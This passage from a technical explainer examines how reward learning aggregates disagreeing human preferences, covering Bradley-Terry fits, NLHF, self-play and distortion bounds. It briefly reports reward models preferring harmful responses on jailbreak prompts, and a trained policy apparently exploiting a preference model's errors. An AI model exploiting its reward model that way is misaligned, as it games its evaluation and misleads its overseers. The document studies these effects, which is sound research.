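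The Bradley-Terry ranking does match the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds noise that is independent and has the same, reasonably shaped distribution for every response. That condition fails here because people differ much more about the grants than about other content. A better algorithm couldn't solve the problem in general either. If low-income students gained 1 unit instead of 10, the information would lower average utility by 0.6, but the comparisons would be the same.

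Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and models the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. The spread is meant to represent disagreement and other hidden context, so it doesn't vanish with more data.

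The researchers tested both versions on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models were not told which standard applied. They checked how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also checked how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The "cautious" models in the table judged each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

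| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
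| Fixed set of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models detected the mixture of standards. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

The improvement on jailbreaks came entirely from caution, since without caution, both new models did worse than the standard one. Caution makes sense when a response is helpful by one standard and dangerous by another, but a cautious model would still leave out the Pell Grant information, because the 1st percentile for that information is a loss of 1. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

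### Majority labels

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every win rate in the data is then 0% or 100%, and a response's average win rate is the share of other responses it beats by majority vote. Ranking responses by this share is Copeland's rule. In the example with five people, A wins two majority votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

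In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that this method respects unanimity if each response can have its own score. It also ranks first any response that beats every other by majority vote. But it ignores the size of each majority, so a vote of 3 to 2 counts as much as one of 5 to 0, and the 20% of students who need the grants have no influence. Arrow's theorem implies that Copeland's rule also violates independence.

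Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF already has these advantages in practice. Developers rarely pay two people to label the same pair, and if each pair is labeled by exactly one person, every observed win rate is 0% or 100% without further processing. A standard fit then follows Copeland's rule. The researchers offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite violating many of the criteria for a good voting rule.

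The "majority" for each pair is now a single person. Suppose we label the three pairs in the five-person example by asking a randomly chosen person about each. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. When the labels have a winner, the fit ranks it first, but that winner is B more often than A, even though a majority of the population prefers A to each alternative.

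The argument also requires a label for every pair of responses to a prompt, which typical datasets don't have. InstructGPT's rankings cover every pair, but if one annotator ranks all the responses, the result is just her ranking. A real reward model also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it effectively averages many annotators' judgments of similar responses, which makes the win rates fractional again.

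Xiao and colleagues concede that unanimity can still fail under their assumption. They call RLHF's agreement with majority criteria "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labelling. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that people agree about many comparisons, in which case the choice of voting rule makes little difference.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, and the number of wordings in a dataset can change the scores of other answers. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 55%, so A ranks first. If developers add a paraphrase of C that has the same win rates as C against A and B, A's average falls to 56.7% and B's rises to 60%, so B ranks first.

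This can happen when people disagree in ways that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. It can't happen if the model describes their choices exactly, because one set of scores then fits every pair. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates and propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In the example, C and its paraphrase would split C's original weight, and A would stay first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates have little effect on the scores under this weighting. In a test with answers to one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

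The repair depends on how developers measure similarity. The proof assumes that people feel similarly about similar responses, but "take no more than 4 grams a day" and "take no more than 40 grams a day" are almost the same text. A measure that treats them as duplicates would give both less weight, even though the difference in dose matters most.

### Violations of unanimity

If annotators have transitive preferences and every response can have its own score, a Bradley-Terry fit scores response D above response C whenever everyone prefers D to C. Anyone who prefers C to a third response also prefers D to it, so D has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model calculates scores from features that many responses share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can then score C above D even though everyone prefers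 D.

A simplified version of their construction has four responses. Everyone gains half a unit of utility for each point of accuracy. Each word also adds 1 unit for two thirds of people and subtracts 1 unit for the other third.

| Response | Words | Accuracy | Utility for people who like long answers | Utility for people who like short answers | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 220 | −180 | 0.85 |
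| B | 160 | 80 | 200 | −120 | 0.56 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 110 | −90 | 0 |
| D | 99 | 23 | 110.5 | −87.5 | −0.005 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the best linear fit gives D the lower score. The fit gives a word about eight times the weight of a point of accuracy, although people disagree about length and all value accuracy. The model has only two weights, and the five disputed comparisons largely determine them. Ranking C and D correctly would barely lower the loss, because they are so similar, and would require weights that fit the other comparisons worse.

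Ge and colleagues prove the result for a broad class of convex loss functions. Majority labels don't solve the problem, because every linear method that uses only majority preferences can violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also construct failures for more flexible models, including polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model grows and don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

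*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured this on real rankings from groups of five people, who each ranked four statements written by a language model. A linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. These rates may not hold for the reward models that developers use, which are much more complex than a linear model on top of fixed text features.

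A more detailed representation of the responses gives a reward model more freedom in scoring them, but it can't remove disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from differences between responses that the representation misses, and the second from preferences that no score can fit, such as Condorcet cycles. More detail reduces the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles. In the paper's experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, presumably because of imperfect fitting, since a model can always leave extra detail unused and do at least as well.

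Researchers have proposed several ways to restore unanimity:

- Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects unanimity, under further assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount. Developers would need unusual control over their data, and the model could still violate majority preferences.
- Ge and colleagues fill a ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins that a linear model can put in that place without violating unanimity. The method also respects majority preferences whenever a linear model can represent them, but it assumes that a linear model could reproduce each annotator's own ranking.
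- Nasipuri and colleagues allow each response a small adjustment to its linear score and penalise both the adjustments and the preferences that the linear part gets wrong. The linear part alone reversed only 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of other majority preferences, on the same rankings they had fitted it to. The adjustments themselves are useless for new responses.

All three repairs are designed to put responses in the right order, but not to make the gaps between scores reflect how much people care.

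## Can a policy be trained on comparisons without a reward score?

A model that gives each response one score can't represent a Condorcet cycle. Developers can instead train a policy directly to win comparisons. IPO partly does this, by maximising how often people prefer the policy's responses to those of a fixed comparison policy. But a policy that beats one opponent may lose to another, so *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a policy that no opponent beats.

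### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) starts with a preference model, $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$. In Munos and colleagues' version, a language model estimates this probability from the prompt and both responses. Developers train it as a classifier on human comparisons. The preference model doesn't have to assume that the probability of people preferring A to C follows from how A and C each compare with B. With unlimited data, it would learn the true proportion of people who prefer one response to the other for every pair, whereas Bradley-Terry scores can also depend on how often developers compare each pair.

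The next step treats two policies as players in a game. Each gives a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. The goal is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

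$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy guarantees a win rate of at least one half against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent can copy it. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

This objective is still an average, but of probabilities. It is the share of comparisons that a policy would win, so it doesn't depend on a link function or the scale of a fitted reward.

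### What the equilibrium looks like

If there is no KL penalty and the policy can take any shape, NLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Halpern and colleagues trace to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn. The rule's outcome is a lottery over responses that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other lottery. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also describes this equivalence, and contrasts it with RLHF without a penalty, which always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

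Suppose 40% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 25% rank them B, C, A, and 35% rank them C, A, B. Then 75% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle with margins of 50, 30 and 20 percentage points. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities of the three responses in the equilibrium mixture. Each response must gain as much from the one it beats as it loses to the one that beats it:

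$$0.5\,p_B = 0.2\,p_C, \qquad 0.3\,p_C = 0.5\,p_A, \qquad 0.2\,p_A = 0.3\,p_B.$$

The solution is 30% A, 20% B and 50% C. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Always giving A, for example, would win 75% of the time against B, 40% against C and 50% against A, which averages 50% when weighted by the shares in the mixture.

A Bradley-Terry fit to the same data ranks A first, because A has the highest average win rate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response equally often, the RLHF policy would give A 91% of the time, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

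If enough people change their minds that 55% prefer A to C, A beats both alternatives. Any policy that sometimes gives B or C then loses to one that always gives A, so the equilibrium changes from a mixture to always giving A. The same would happen if the majorities were 51%. In the earlier example with five people, where the Bradley-Terry fit favoured B, the equilibrium is also to always give A, because A beats each of the other responses by 3 to 2.

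Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium responds smoothly to small changes in the population, while the response with the highest reward can change abruptly. The equilibrium does change smoothly as long as majority preferences form a cycle, but it can jump when a small change breaks the cycle. If 50.1% of people prefer C to A, the equilibrium gives C 62% of the time and A 37%, but if 50.1% prefer A to C, it gives A every time.

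A KL penalty makes such changes gradual. Each player now pays $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference policy, and the game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a "quantal response equilibrium". It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

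This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. In the cycle above, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy produces A 41% of the time, B 22% and C 37%. With only two responses, training multiplies the odds of the majority's favourite by $\exp((p - \tfrac12)/\beta)$, where $p$ is the size of the majority. If the two start out equally likely, a 51% majority raises the favourite's probability to only 52.5% when $\beta$ is 0.1, but to 78% when $\beta$ is 0.008, the value in Munos and colleagues' main experiments.

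### Training by self-play

Language models have far too many possible responses for anyone to solve these equations directly, so developers approximate the equilibrium by having a policy compete with itself. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a simple procedure:

1. Sample several responses from the current policy.
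2. Have a person or a preference model compare them.
3. Use the share of comparisons that each response wins as its reward.
4. Update the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeat.

Earlier methods trained two competing policies, which tends to be unstable and requires storing both. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough, because the game between them is symmetric and two policies that start out identical would always receive the same updates.

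The reward in this procedure changes as the policy does. Suppose A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the policy gives A too often, C starts to win more comparisons. As C becomes common, B does better, and then A again. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it, so the basic guarantee covers only the average of all the policies produced during training. Storing that average is impractical for a large language model.

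Munos and colleagues addressed this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The blend dampens the circling, so the latest policy itself converges. After $T$ updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. But with $\beta = 0.008$, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates, which guarantees very little. The proof also assumes exact updates, which a neural network can only approximate.

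Newer methods change the reward or the game. Zhang and colleagues proposed using the log-odds of winning instead of the probability. This brings back the Bradley-Terry model's emphasis on near-certain preferences, although they limit it by bounding the scores. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) object that NLHF is pessimistic because it optimises against a worst-case opponent. Their alternative starts with a response from the reference policy and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. The trained policy is the distribution this process converges to.

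Koriyama and Liang also prove that their method and NLHF both stay close to RLHF when preferences are nearly transitive. The first training step then has almost the same effect as RLHF that uses each response's average advantage over the reference policy as its reward. The second step adds most of the correction for cycles. Nobody knows how often people's pooled preferences between chatbot responses are cyclic, but if the cycles are weak, developers can't expect much benefit from replacing the reward.

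### Representing cycles with vectors

A preference model that reads two responses together has to make 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair of 100 responses, and its answer can depend on which response comes first. Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model avoids both problems by reading each response once and giving it a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, response $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are

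$$s(y_1 \succ y_2) = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2.$$

If the two vectors have length 1, this is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time, so the vectors represent a perfect cycle. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_1 - a_2$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Vectors with more components add up several such terms, and with enough terms the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

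Huang and colleagues found that this design cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per response, it can't do so for any cycle, because a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle surround the centre of the circle. Longer vectors make it possible for some cycles, but at any fixed length there are cycles that no response can beat entirely. Huang and colleagues therefore give each response an ordinary score as well as a vector, so the log-odds are a difference in scores plus a cyclic term, as in the Hodge decomposition. A response with a high enough score can then beat every member of the cycle.

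The researchers also developed a form of self-play that emphasises the scores at first. In round $t$, it multiplies the difference in scores by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic term by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic term therefore has no influence in the first round and only 42% of its full weight in the third and final round of the experiments.

### Results on ordinary data

Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both trained preference models on about 80,000 comparisons that had not been arranged into cycles. Both teams tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Huang et al. also used RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the vector length that did best on each test.

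| Test and experimenters | Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Scores plus cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
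| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The one large gain, 7.4 points, shrank to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues trained a stronger Bradley-Terry model. The remaining gains are small and may have little to do with cycles. A test of which response to a prompt is best contains no cycles to predict, so the extra numbers may help only by making the model more flexible.

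Better preference models do not necessarily produce better policies. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by self-play and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the model's responses against GPT-4 Turbo's own. After three rounds with the smaller preference models, the policy trained on vectors won 48.3% of comparisons and the one trained on Bradley-Terry scores won 44.2%. But the vector-trained policy wrote longer responses. When the evaluation corrected for length, it won 37.7% and the Bradley-Terry policy won 42.2%. The correction reversed the result in all four settings they tested.

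Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With the smaller preference models, their full method won 44.8% of length-corrected comparisons, compared with 40.1% for self-play with Bradley-Terry scores. With the larger ones, the figures were 41.9% and 40.6%. One human annotator checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88% of them. Both methods used self-play, so the experiment tests the preference model, not whether self-play is better than RLHF.

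Munos and colleagues compared the two approaches on text summarisation. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons, and the preference model agreed with held-out human judgments slightly more often (78% against 76%). They then used the language model PaLM 2 Large, instead of people, to judge the trained policies. Against RLHF, the best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of the time and plain self-play won 48.9%. The other five versions of Nash-MD, which differed only in how they blended the opponent, won between 28% and 56%.

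Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better, and the RLHF policy also had a different KL penalty. The experiment does support training against an opponent that adapts. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy beat it 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF policy in 85% of comparisons, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the preference model's errors in comparisons with the reference policy.

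When preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium methods behave as the theory predicts. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a language model trained with an equilibrium method on cyclic preferences among three colours named each colour about a third of the time, while one trained with RLHF settled on a single colour. Swamy and colleagues obtained similar results with simulated groups of people. They also trained simulated robots using comparisons from a computer program, and self-play often learned faster than a method with a reward model. But when they flipped some labels at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, because a reward model averages out such errors.

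### Objections and replies

Training without a score takes more computation per response, since a response's win rate depends on at least one other response to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues sampled five responses for each prompt in every round. The extra computation is small for developers who already sample several responses per prompt for ordinary reinforcement learning, and using vectors keeps the computation for comparisons small. The instability of self-play is a more serious concern, since the convergence proofs assume exact updates and the results for Nash-MD varied greatly with one setting.

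Another objection is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. For a question about the dose of a medicine, where this would be alarming, the right answer presumably beats every other, so the equilibrium without a penalty doesn't randomise. When preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer another answer whichever one is fixed, and Swamy and colleagues argue that a mixture at least avoids disappointing the same large group every time.

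However, the mixture does not represent groups in proportion to their size. In the worked example, C is the favourite of 35% of people but appears half the time. When one response beats all others, a minority as large as 49% never gets the response it prefers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead aims for policies that reflect each group's share of the population.

Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to C, so the lottery always gives A. Developers then add a paraphrase of A that 90% of people prefer to A, but 50.1% prefer C to the paraphrase. The three responses now form a cycle, and the lottery gives C 99.5% of the time. A KL penalty would reduce this shift, but it would also keep the policy closer to its starting point.

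The most important objection for reward learning is that NLHF doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If 51 people gain 1 unit of utility from A and 49 gain 10 units from B, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always chooses A, although B has the higher average utility. Adding a penalty makes the policy depend on the size of the majority, but still not on how strongly people feel. Defenders can reply that the comparisons don't contain this information, so RLHF can't recover it either. They can also reply that the worst-case guarantee maximal lotteries give on average utility is close to the best that comparisons allow.

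That reply is less convincing when a policy has to trade one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum compare a model that corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt with a model that has better style on two others. If 99.9% of people prefer the medical correction and 75% prefer each improvement in style, the correction adds 6.9 to the total Bradley-Terry reward and the style improvements together add 2.2, so the medical model scores higher. But the stylish model wins 50.03% of direct comparisons across the three prompts, so a developer who had to choose one of the two and followed NLHF without a penalty would always choose the stylish one.

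## How much average utility can be lost when only comparisons are known?

Even if everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, an option's win rate does not show whether it raises average utility. Suppose two populations compare options A and B, and everyone has a choice sharpness of 1. In the first population, everyone gains 0.405 in utility from A instead of B, so each person chooses A 60% of the time. In the second, 65% gain 2.48 and choose A 92% of the time, while the other 35% lose 8 and almost never choose it. A wins 60% of comparisons in both populations, but it raises average utility by 0.405 in the first and lowers it by 1.19 in the second.

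The win rates match because the logistic function is nearly flat for large gaps. If the 35% lost only 4, A would raise average utility by 0.21, but its win rate would rise only to 60.6%. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises with any link function that isn't a straight line. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can use anonymous comparisons, however many it receives, to learn how responses rank by average utility.

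### How researchers measure the loss

A method that can't always find the best option may still come close. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this for voting rules in 2006, called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility available}}{\text{average utility of the method's choice}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best option, and a distortion of 2 means it sometimes achieves only half the available utility.

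The ratio requires a meaningful zero, which a cardinal scale doesn't have. If two options have average utilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their ratio is 1.125, but subtracting 0.75 from everyone's utilities changes it to 3. The ratio also requires a common range, because no method could guarantee anything if one person's loss could be arbitrarily large. Researchers therefore assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, or that each person's utilities add up to 1. Either assumption limits how far one person's interests can outweigh another's, so it partly settles how to compare different people's utilities, which Robbins thought no evidence could do.

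Even with such limits, rankings guarantee very little. Suppose Ann ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D, Bob ranks them C, B, D, A, and Cat ranks them D, B, A, C. B has the highest Borda score and beats every other option by two votes to one. But if each person's utility is 1 for their favourite and 0 for everything else, B's average utility is 0, while each other option's is 1/3. The Borda rule therefore has infinite distortion, and so does any rule that always elects an option that beats every other by majority vote.

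Choosing the option with the most first places is safer. With $m$ options, at least a fraction $1/m$ of people rank the winner first. If each person's utilities add up to 1, her favourite gives her utility of at least $1/m$, so the winner's average utility is at least $1/m^2$ and the distortion is at most $m^2$. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reports that no rule that picks a single option can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Even for rules that choose at random, distortion grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. A chatbot has so many possible responses that these guarantees are too weak to be useful.

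### What noisy comparisons can guarantee

Gölz and colleagues found bounds that don't depend on the number of responses by assuming that people's choices are noisy. In their model, each person has her own utilities, between 0 and 1, for the responses to one prompt. She chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta[u(y)-u(z)])$, where the choice sharpness $\eta$ ($\beta$ in their notation) is the same for everyone. The bounds apply to an unlimited number of people who each make at least one comparison.

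Giving everyone the same $\eta$ is a strong assumption about how their utilities compare. If a careful annotator and a hurried one care equally about a response, the careful one chooses more consistently, so the model treats her as caring more.

If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with utility, win rates would reveal average utility and the distortion would be 1. The logistic function bends, and Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

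$$\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

The numerator on the left is the slope of the choice probability for tiny gaps in utility, and the denominator is its average slope up to the largest possible gap of 1. For large $\eta$, the bound is close to $\eta/2$.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is an even split. Suppose $\eta$ is 4.6, so people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. About 2.3% of people give response A a utility of 1 and all other responses 0. The remaining 97.7% give A a utility of 0 and all other responses 0.01. The small group's strong preference for A exactly offsets the large group's weak preference against it, so every response wins half of its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times that of any other response (just under 0.01), but the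 comparisons don't distinguish A from the others. With many responses, a method would almost certainly pick one of the others.

NLHF, which trains a policy that no rival beats, achieves this bound exactly. Write $U$ for average utility. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the win rate of any policy $\pi$ against another policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\,U(\pi) - \Big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\Big)\,U(\pi').$$

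Let $\pi$ be the NLHF policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

RLHF without a KL penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score, which measures how well a response does against a random response rather than the best one. The proof therefore has to compare the chosen response with the best one indirectly, using the average response as an intermediate step. This requires applying the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

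| Choice sharpness $\eta$ | How often people choose the worst possible response over the best | Distortion of NLHF, and the best any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true distortion may be lower than the value in the last column, but it is always worse than NLHF's if there are at least three responses. For large $\eta$, it is at least about $\eta$, twice NLHF's. All the bounds increase with $\eta$ because people who choose more sharply make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong a preference is.

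Gölz and colleagues point out that the results also apply to public leaderboards that rank chatbots by Bradley-Terry scores. Each "person" is then a user with a particular prompt, and a chatbot's average utility is its average usefulness across users and prompts. A lower-ranked chatbot could be about $\eta$ times as useful as the top-ranked one.

### RLHF with a KL constraint

Developers usually keep the trained policy close to the reference policy, so the fair comparison is with the best policy that is equally close. NLHF's guarantee stays the same under this constraint, for any reference policy and any way of choosing the pairs to compare. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

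The following example, adapted from their proof, has a choice sharpness of 10.

| Response | Utility for 9,995 people in 10,000 | Utility for the other 5 | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.037% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.055% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve C. The reward model then scores A and B by how often they beat C, and B scores higher because five enthusiasts count for more than a slight preference among everyone else. This does no harm if the policy can always give C. But suppose the reference policy gives A and B about half the time each, and C so rarely that the constraint prevents training from making it common. RLHF can then only move probability between A and B. If the constraint is loose enough, the trained policy gives B nearly every time, and average utility is about 200 times lower than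 if it gave A.

People who compare A and B directly choose A 73% of the time. A single set of scores can't fit all three win rates, so the reward model fits the common pairs and gets this rarely compared one wrong. NLHF avoids this error by using the direct comparison.

The loss depends heavily on choice sharpness, $\eta$. With the same utilities and a minority just large enough to put B ahead, A's average utility is about 640 times B's when $\eta$ is 10, but only about 9 times when $\eta$ is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no limit, for any $\eta$, if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

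### A defence of RLHF

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), who include Nika Haghtalab, an author of the earlier paper, answer this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They study a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a fixed range, and they assume that individual choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

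They conclude that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, not from RLHF itself. In the example above, C makes up most of the comparison data but almost none of the reference policy's output. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the two distributions. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is proportional to $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times $\eta$, which is the best possible growth rate.

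Because $B$ is a logarithm, even large mismatches have a limited effect. $B$ is 6.9 when a response is a thousand times as common in one distribution as in the other, and 13.8 when it is a million times as common. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers are compatible. Developers who collect comparisons of their own reference policy's responses are close to the favourable case, while those who reuse comparisons of other models' responses may not be. Even in the favourable case, the result shows only that RLHF's distortion grows at the same rate as NLHF's, so it could still be several times as large.

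### Worst cases and ordinary cases

In the population that proves the lower bound, every response is nearly worthless to nearly everyone, and the best differs from the rest by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 2.34 therefore does not mean that a typical method loses more than half of the available utility. Larger absolute losses are possible in other populations. Suppose $\eta$ is 4.6, 40% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 60% value A at 0 and B at 0.35. B wins 50.4% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.21, compared with 0.40 for A.

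Shirali and colleagues looked for evidence of such preferences in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the possible answers to each question as options and estimated each political group's utilities from how often its members gave each answer. For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer had the highest Borda score, but "not at all likely" had the highest average utility.

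Across all the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of cases and the top answer in 9%. These figures measure how sensitive the ranking is, not how much utility people would lose. They also depend on the assumption that everyone in a political group has the same utilities.

In another experiment, Shirali and colleagues relabelled a chatbot dataset using three simulated types of user: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the mixed labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average utility of the three types. The implicit rewards of a policy trained with DPO did so for only 67.4%. A single score can therefore order most pairs correctly even when users disagree sharply, at least when they disagree about something as simple as length.

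### Asking each person more than once

Developers can distinguish the two populations at the start of this section by asking everyone the same question twice. In the first population, 36% of people choose A both times, since each does so with probability $0.6^2$. In the second, 55% do, because most of those who choose A once would nearly always choose it again. This works only if developers record which answers came from the same person and each person's mistakes are independent. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it would appear to have a strong preference.

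Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of answers to estimate how much utility differences vary between people, then adjust DPO for that variation. The adjustment is an approximation that suits moderate disagreement. In the second population, the true variance is 25, but their formula gives about 6 even when it starts from the correct average. Repeating the question also can't easily reveal how much utility people lose from A. Someone who loses 8 chooses A about once in 3,000 comparisons, and someone who loses 80 practically never does.

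If developers know what types of people there are and can ask all of them, they can calculate the average exactly. Suppose a person of type $i$ gains $\Delta_i$ from A. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness of 1,

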